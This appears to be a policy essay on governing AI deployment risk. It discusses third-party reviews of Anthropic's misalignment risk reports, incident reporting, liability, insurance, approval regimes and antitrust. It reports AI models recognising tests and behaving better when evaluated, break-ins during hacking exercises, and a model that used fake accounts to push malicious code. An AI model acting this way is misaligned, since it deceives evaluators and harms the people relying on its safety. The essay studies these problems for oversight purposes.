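METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report before the new arrangement began. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause it. They gave less weight to Anthropic's training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

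This review shows that outsiders with access to private evidence can find weaknesses that the public can't. But METR didn't measure a failure rate, and it agreed with Anthropic on the basis of a judgement about capability that could soon be out of date. In November, with much more access, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that catastrophic risk had been low. It also found that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. The two reviews cover different risks, so comparing them doesn't show how much the extra access helped.

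Preparing evidence for outsiders can itself uncover failures that a developer missed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found the three break-ins it reported in July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, while gathering material for METR, staff discovered some transcripts they had missed and found a fourth case in them. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

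The failure rate depends on what counts as a use. Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is 1 in 120 million. The first rate is more useful to an adopter judging the risk in hacking exercises, because the larger search included many tasks that gave the model no opportunity to fail in this way.

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, she says, so an auditor has no clear standard to apply. She wants companies to publish more evidence instead of asking the public to trust an evaluator's private judgement. Her objection is much weaker for ordinary faults, such as wrong refund advice, where evaluators can agree on what counts as a failure.

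### Evaluators who depend on the companies they assess

METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Donors therefore cover most of its costs. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR still can't act as a check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and Anthropic can end its access at will. METR also acknowledges that some of its employees have close friends at AI companies, and similar ties might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

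Anthropic's own criteria support part of this criticism. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally, yet METR can't do this work without Anthropic's cooperation. METR's harsh review in October is evidence that it will criticise a company that could have silenced it, but weaker evidence of what it would do if it might lose all future access because of a finding.

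### Learning from aviation's near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, set up a confidential reporting system the next year. But pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The space agency NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over the system in 1976, and the FAA pays for it. NASA now receives about 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. Its analysts remove names, warn the industry about urgent hazards and publish many of the reports. The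 AI Incident Database, by comparison, was adding about 35 incidents a month.

A pilot who reports an unintentional breach of the rules within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the breach involved a crime or an accident. The reports show how things go wrong but not how often, because a rise in reports may only mean that pilots have become more willing to send them.

Immunity for reporting mistakes would matter less to many users of AI than it does in aviation. An airline whose chatbot gives a wrong answer seldom has to fear a regulator, so it would gain little by reporting the error. The aviation model would work better in medicine or finance, where regulators can punish mistakes, and among employees of AI companies who fear losing their jobs.

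Current laws mostly rely on compulsion instead. The table compares three reporting duties in force in 2026.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Who sees the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's law on frontier AI | Catastrophic harm, injuries from loss of control, and some cases of models deceiving their developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State officials; the public gets anonymous summaries from 2027 |
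| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | EU and national officials |
| US federal order on self-driving cars | Crashes above a set severity | Five days for serious crashes, monthly for others | Federal officials, who publish most of the data |

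OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy both the Californian law and the EU code, so a large developer can prepare for both at once. But none of the three rules would have required Air Canada to report its chatbot, or a hospital to report that its sepsis model had missed patients. They also don't require companies to report how much people use each system. California did require companies testing self-driving cars to report their mileage, which is why Pan and colleagues could calculate failure rates for those cars but not for AI agents.

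Voluntary reporting can be even vaguer. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes a question on whether an organisation uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks. One participant answered "yes", which gives other adopters no usable information.

### Tests that go out of date and models that recognise them

A shared test loses value when the vendor changes the model. Technology managers interviewed in *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026) recommend retesting after each change. If the vendor updates its model four times a year, full retesting would cost $500,000, or $10,000 for each of the 50 hospitals. The total is too much for most hospitals to pay alone, but sharing it may be worthwhile. The vendor could also keep the old version available until the hospitals have tested the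 new one. Pan and colleagues suggest treating every update as a repair and recording whether failures become rarer from one version to the next, which would show buyers whether a vendor's updates usually help.

Failure rates are harder to measure in models that recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but in only 0.1% of tasks it recognises as tests, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Evaluators would measure a rate of 0.19%, less than a fifth of the true rate, and running more tests wouldn't correct the error.

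Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when evaluators repeated the British exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

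Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by studying records of real work, where models have no test to recognise. This is a strong argument for letting evaluators into AI companies, and Apollo plans to check whether OpenAI's models have tried to undermine human control during internal use. But a model has to be used before it produces such records.

### Who would still test first?

Sharing results also weakens the incentive to test first. An airline that spends $125,000 on a test and publishes the result gives its rivals the same knowledge for free. If it could keep the result private for three months, it would have a head start, but other airlines' customers might suffer from faults the first airline already knew about. One compromise is to report dangerous faults immediately and the overall failure rate later. Hospitals in different cities need less incentive, because they lose little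 when others learn from their tests.

Developers face a similar problem, because one that discloses a failure rate of 1 in 5,000 may lose customers to a rival that discloses nothing. If developers are tested together, none has to disclose first. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month, with access to each company's most capable internal models. But participation was voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad result could have stayed out.

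## Which rules and contracts could keep cautious organisations from losing out?

Better information about failure rates doesn't end a race by itself. The two airlines in the earlier dilemma both deployed the chatbot immediately, although they knew they would learn within a year whether it was reliable. A rule or contract can help only if it changes one of their expected payoffs.

The table shows what one airline expects under different arrangements, in thousands of dollars, when the chatbot has a 60% chance of being reliable.

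| Arrangement | Both deploy | It deploys alone | It waits alone | Both wait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | −31 | 44 | −38.2 | 8.2 | Both deploy |
| Deployer pays 50 if unreliable | −51 | 24 | −38.2 | 8.2 | One deploys |
| Deployer pays 100 if unreliable | −71 | 4 | −38.2 | 8.2 | Both wait |
| Vendor refunds 100 if unreliable | 5.4 | 80.4 | −38.2 | 8.2 | Both deploy |
| Lone deployer pays its rival 60 if reliable | −31 | 8 | −2.2 | 8.2 | Both wait |
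| Nobody may deploy for a year | – | – | – | 8.2 | Both wait |

### Making deployers pay for failures

Suppose an airline must pay *X* if it deploys a chatbot that proves unreliable. The chance of that is 40%, so deploying is worth 0.4*X* less on average, whatever the rival does. An airline that waits never has to pay, because it deploys only a chatbot that has proved reliable. If the rival deploys, waiting costs 38.2 and deploying costs 31 + 0.4*X*, so waiting is better once *X* exceeds about 18. If the rival waits, waiting is worth 8.2 and deploying is worth 44 − 0.4*X*, so waiting is better once *X* exceeds about 90.

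If *X* is between 18 and 90, one airline deploys and the other waits. The one that waits still expects to lose 38.2, because liability doesn't compensate it for lost business. It waits only because it would expect to lose even more by deploying too. Moderate liability can therefore stop a rush without protecting the cautious firm.

Actual awards are often too small to have even this effect. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay its misled customer C$812, including interest and fees, and few people would bring a claim for that amount. At about $800 a case, an airline would have to lose 23 cases to pay the $18,000 that would end the rush, and more than 110 to pay the $90,000 that would make both airlines wait. If victims recover only a fifth of what the law allows, the legal penalties have to be five times as large, or about $90,000 and $450,000. Group lawsuits and fines can narrow the gap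 between what the law allows and what firms pay, but not if the firm would go bankrupt before it paid.

Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful, while under *negligence* it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Negligence gives firms a reason to do trial runs, because a good trial run is evidence of care. But courts judge reasonable care partly by what other firms do, so skipping the trial run looks more reasonable if every airline skips it.

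A revised EU directive extends strict liability to software, including AI, that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury and damage to property or data, so it wouldn't help a customer misled by a chatbot about a refund. It also applies mainly to manufacturers, so an organisation that chooses a bad system may escape liability.

Liability can also deter useful products. Gans cites a 2022 study by Galasso and Luo, which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. That is a large response to a legal change that was only a possibility, though the figure doesn't show how many of the missing implants would have been safe.

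Some companies want legal protection from lawsuits if they follow safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes this in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Such protection would reward a firm for passing the official test but remove much of its reason to look for failures that the test misses.

### Approval before sale

A shared waiting period forces both airlines to wait, so neither has to trust the other to do so. The wait helps only if somebody tests the chatbot in the meantime, because otherwise the airlines face the same dilemma a year later.

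Since 1962, when Congress tightened the law after the thalidomide disaster, American drug companies have had to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe before selling it. A company that runs careful trials therefore doesn't lose sales to a rival that skips them. The law also gives the company that tests first a protection that AI developers don't get when they publish their test results. For five years after approving a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA generally won't accept an application for a copy that relies on the first company's trials.

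The main drawback of an approval process is delay. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory process. In the airlines' case, a delay that long would do more harm than good. Suppose the 125 of savings that each airline loses to competition goes to passengers. The total value to airlines and passengers is then 88 if both airlines deploy now and 153 if both wait a year. The value of waiting falls by about 9% with each further year, and drops below 88 when the total wait reaches nearly seven years. If an unreliable chatbot would also cost each airline's customers 50, waiting up to 13 years would be better than deploying now. An approval process can therefore take longer where failures do more harm.

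Economists have argued for decades about whether drug approval takes too long. In 1973 Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year. But the number of new drugs also fell in Britain, though less sharply, so the law probably explains only part of the American decline.

AI fits this model imperfectly because vendors keep changing it. Since 2022, American law has let makers of medical devices get approval for a plan that describes what they will change and how they will test the changes. They can then make those changes without a new application. A general chatbot is harder to approve because it has thousands of uses, each with its own failure rate. A regulator could approve it for answering questions about baggage but forbid it from giving medical advice.

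Amodei proposes regulating the most advanced AI models the way the FAA regulates aircraft. An outside body would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four risks: that it could assist cyberattacks, help people make biological weapons, get out of human control, or automate AI research. The government could block a model if it found any of these risks unacceptable. The computing threshold would spare small developers the cost of testing. But the tests wouldn't cover wrong refund advice or missed cases of sepsis, so organisations using a model would still have to test for those themselves.

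Approval requirements can also protect established companies. If products already on sale are exempt, an old system with a high failure rate stays on the market while a better new one waits for approval. A regulator can avoid this by setting a deadline for old products to pass the same test.

### Waiting longer where harm would last

Acemoglu and Lensman ask how long a whole economy should wait. In their model, each sector can switch to a new technology that makes output grow faster. The technology may turn out to be harmful, and some sectors that have adopted it then can't switch back. They give schools as a possible example, since it may be impossible to remove chatbots from them even if it becomes clear that students learn less. A sector should switch when its gain this year exceeds the product of four quantities:

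- the chance that the technology is harmful
- the chance that the harm, if it exists, appears this year
- the chance that the sector would then be unable to switch back
- the cost of being unable to switch back, including lasting damage.

The estimated chance that a new technology is harmful falls as years pass without a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman start that chance at 20% and assume that a harmful technology would take 20 years on average to show its harm. They also assume that half of the sectors that adopt it could not switch back, and that the damage would range from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. By their formula, only about 3% of sectors should have switched to the new technology after 20 years, 78% after 40, and all of them after about 43.

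Private firms would adopt the technology too early because they ignore some of the damage to others. In one illustration, the damage in one sector is four times the sector's output, but firms there take only half of it into account. The whole economy then adopts the technology roughly 12 years too early. A tax could correct this, but it would have to differ between sectors. Firms in that sector would want to adopt after about 29 years, when the right tax would be about 20% of their output. To calculate the tax, a government would need to know the damage from a disaster that had never happened.

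Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a simpler rule, which bans the technology for some years in the sectors where it could do most harm and leaves the others free. They call this a regulatory sandbox, though that term usually means a supervised trial. They prove that some ban of this kind is better than no regulation, but a badly chosen one could be worse. Unlike a single tax on all sectors, a ban can change which sectors adopt first. This matters if firms would lose least in the sectors that could do most damage to society. A social media company, for example, might profit from disinformation that harms everyone else.

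The estimate of 40 years or more depends heavily on its assumptions. If a harmful technology took five years on average to reveal its harm instead of 20, the same formula would allow full adoption after about 21 years. The 20% starting chance is also weakly supported. Acemoglu and Lensman took a median estimate of about 10% for the risk of human extinction or something similar from a survey of AI experts and doubled it to allow for lesser harms. They acknowledge that faster adoption may be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

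Gans mainly objects to their assumption that society learns about the harm as time passes, however little it uses the technology. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 a year but does damage of 4 a year if the technology is harmful, and next year counts for 10% less than this year. If society learned nothing from using the technology, it should adopt it only if the chance of harm was below 25%. If a year of full use would reveal any harm, and society could then stop, Gans's model supports adoption up to a 39% chance of harm.

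When adoption is irreversible, the results of Gans's model partly match theirs. A government that would otherwise have adopted the technology fully should hold back. But one that would have stayed out may do better to allow a little use, because it might learn that the technology is safe. Laboratory tests can also miss harms that depend on how people respond over time. A new social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless at first but change people's behaviour once it is widely used.

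The case for delaying some uses longer than others is stronger than the case for any particular length of delay. In both models, more caution is better where society can't reverse its decision. A temporary ban on AI that decides medical treatment would protect careful hospitals from hasty rivals, while online shops could keep experimenting with product recommendations.

### Insurance and warranties

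Insurance doesn't change the average payoffs in the table if the insurer charges a fair price. An airline with a 40% chance of owing 50 would pay a premium of 20 instead. Insurance mainly encourages firms that dislike risk to deploy sooner.

Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, found this effect in a simulation. A language model made the decisions for 300 imaginary firms over 300 days. The firms could rent AI from four vendors, and in half of the runs they could insure against its failures. To estimate how often AI fails, the researchers had a real AI agent carry out about 68,000 office tasks, such as cleaning up files and drafting emails. When insurance was available, 84% of firms ended up using AI, compared with 75% when it wasn't. Over three pairs of runs, 4 firms went bankrupt in the market with insurance and 13 in the market without it.

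Insured firms may take more risks because someone else pays for their failures, an effect economists call *moral hazard*. Yuan and colleagues held this effect constant, so their simulation can't show whether insurance makes firms more careful. It also included only three pairs of runs, and a language model playing an executive may not respond to danger as an executive would.

Insurers can encourage caution by charging less for systems that have passed a test. In the earlier example, an unreliable chatbot passes a pilot of 1,000 conversations 37% of the time. If a chatbot passes, the chance that it is unreliable falls from 40% to about 20%, and the fair premium from 20 to about 10. The saving covers the pilot's cost of 10.

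Some insurers would rather not cover AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers can spread the cost of unrelated accidents, but a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. An exclusion leaves a firm that adopts AI to pay for failures itself, which gives firms that know about the exclusion more reason to wait.

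If a vendor's warranty refunds the airline's whole cost of 100 when the chatbot proves unreliable, both airlines still deploy at once, but each now gains 5.4 instead of losing 31. The warranty moves the cost of an unreliable chatbot to the vendor, who would lose an average of 36 per airline, which gives it a strong reason to learn the failure rate before selling. A vendor that already knew its chatbot was reliable could offer the warranty at almost no cost, so buyers would have reason to be suspicious of one that refused.

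Software contracts often limit the vendor's liability to the fees the customer has paid. If the subscription makes up 20 of the airline's 100, refunding it adds only about 7 to the value of deploying, and the airline bears the rest of the loss. A vendor can reasonably object that it doesn't control how customers use its system. A workable warranty would therefore have to define what counts as a failure and the conditions of use, as Pan and colleagues recommend for any claim about reliability.

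### Letting latecomers share the gains

Sharing the gains from deployment reduces the loss a cautious firm fears most, the 38.2 it loses by waiting while its rival deploys. Liability and insurance leave that loss unchanged. Suppose an airline that deploys alone must pay its rival *T* if the chatbot proves reliable. If *T* exceeds about 12, an airline does better to wait when its rival deploys. If *T* exceeds about 60, neither airline wants to deploy alone. Tan's proposal that AI developers share their profits relies on the same effect.

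Ordinary contracts can partly protect cautious organisations. A group of hospitals could require a vendor to offer later customers the same price and features as the first ones. A government buying AI could award only part of a contract now and reserve the rest for suppliers whose systems pass a test next year. Rules that make it easy for customers to switch back also help, because the airlines' dilemma disappears if the slower airline would lose less than about 57 of its existing business. Exclusive deals with a vendor have the opposite effect because they prolong the head start.

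Paying a rival directly to delay deploying AI may be illegal. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled that a drug company can break competition law by paying a rival to delay a cheaper copy of its drug. One airline paying another to delay its chatbot would look similar, although the purpose would be to allow time for testing.

### Agreements between competitors

The airlines could agree to wait. Each would then gain 8.2, but each could gain 44 by breaking the agreement, so the agreement would need a penalty of more than 36 for deploying early.

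Competition authorities have good reason to distrust agreements between competitors to delay a product, because outsiders may not be able to tell whether the product is unsafe or an improvement. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back devices that reduced pollution, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required.

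Amodei wrote in September 2026 that some forms of coordination between AI companies would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from competition law so that they could slow down together. The administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted to keep newcomers out. Some senators had tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

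Critics doubt the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible, since a company that wants everyone to slow down could seek either a law or an agreement. But a law also applies to companies that haven't signed an agreement, and elected officials can change it.

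Talking about a slowdown already carries legal risk. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a lawsuit in September accused the four companies of an illegal agreement to slow development that could harm paying subscribers. The accusation doesn't show that an agreement existed, but it may make company lawyers warier of joint safety work.

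For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, questioned competition experts. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law. Many wanted guidance instead, such as letters in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. Another cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and noted that the ruling may prevent courts from weighing safety against harm to competition. If that reading is right, a letter could protect joint testing but probably not an agreement to delay deployment.

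Antitrust law may already let companies cooperate on less controversial safety work. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing legal routes allow more cooperation than the debate suggests. The legally safest way to delay deployment is for the government to require every company to wait, because companies that obey a law haven't agreed with each other to do so.

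### The law in December 2026

Most of the new rules apply to AI developers, and few of them would affect the airlines.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six technology companies | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | Developers and adopters | The EU has moved to postpone the duties from August 2026 to December 2027 |
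| Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | Developers | Passed |
| Frontier AI bills in Congress | Mainly developers | Not law |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies that adopt AI | In force |

The White House accord commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

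The companies have since agreed on deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could keep every promise and still release a model before its auditor had reported. The accord therefore doesn't directly change any of the payoffs in the table, though audits could later help rivals check on each other.

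The EU has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to test general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. The AI Act's rules on high-risk uses matter more to organisations that adopt AI. For example, an employer that uses AI to choose job applicants must put trained people in charge of overseeing it and monitor how it performs.

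*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals in Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models harm outsiders through unintended actions, and would let the government limit how fast AI abilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

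In the second of his essays on pacing, Amodei outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. Only the last two would work like a common waiting period. He says the first steps his company, Anthropic, has taken are voluntary. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework published in June, adds that Congress shouldn't override state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong.

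In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of a company he thinks is winning. His objection is a better argument for an independent regulator than against slowing down.

### Companies that move and countries that don't agree

Strict rules may drive companies to countries with laxer ones, though how much this matters depends on what the rules cover. An airline can't avoid Canadian liability by moving its headquarters if its passengers are in Canada, and the EU's rules apply to any developer that sells there. A company can still refuse to sell in a strict country, and people there then wait longer for useful products as well as dangerous ones. Limits on development are easier to escape, because a developer can train a model abroad and use it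 there to build the next one.

Weak checking has a similar effect, since a company that expects nobody to notice a breach can behave as if the rule didn't exist. A ban on selling a chatbot is fairly easy to enforce because officials can see whether it is on sale, but checking whether a company is secretly training a more advanced model requires access to its computers or staff.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers starting with American rules, although an earlier plan by the same group put international agreement first. Domestic rules would remove the pressure that American companies put on each other, but not the pressure from China. Whether these rules are worth having without an international agreement depends partly on how far Chinese developers are behind American ones.

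The United States and China have begun to talk about this. In September 2026 the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, but gave no details. Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but that neither government included it in its written statements. Through the hotline, each country can learn about incidents the other chooses to report, but not whether the other has slowed down.
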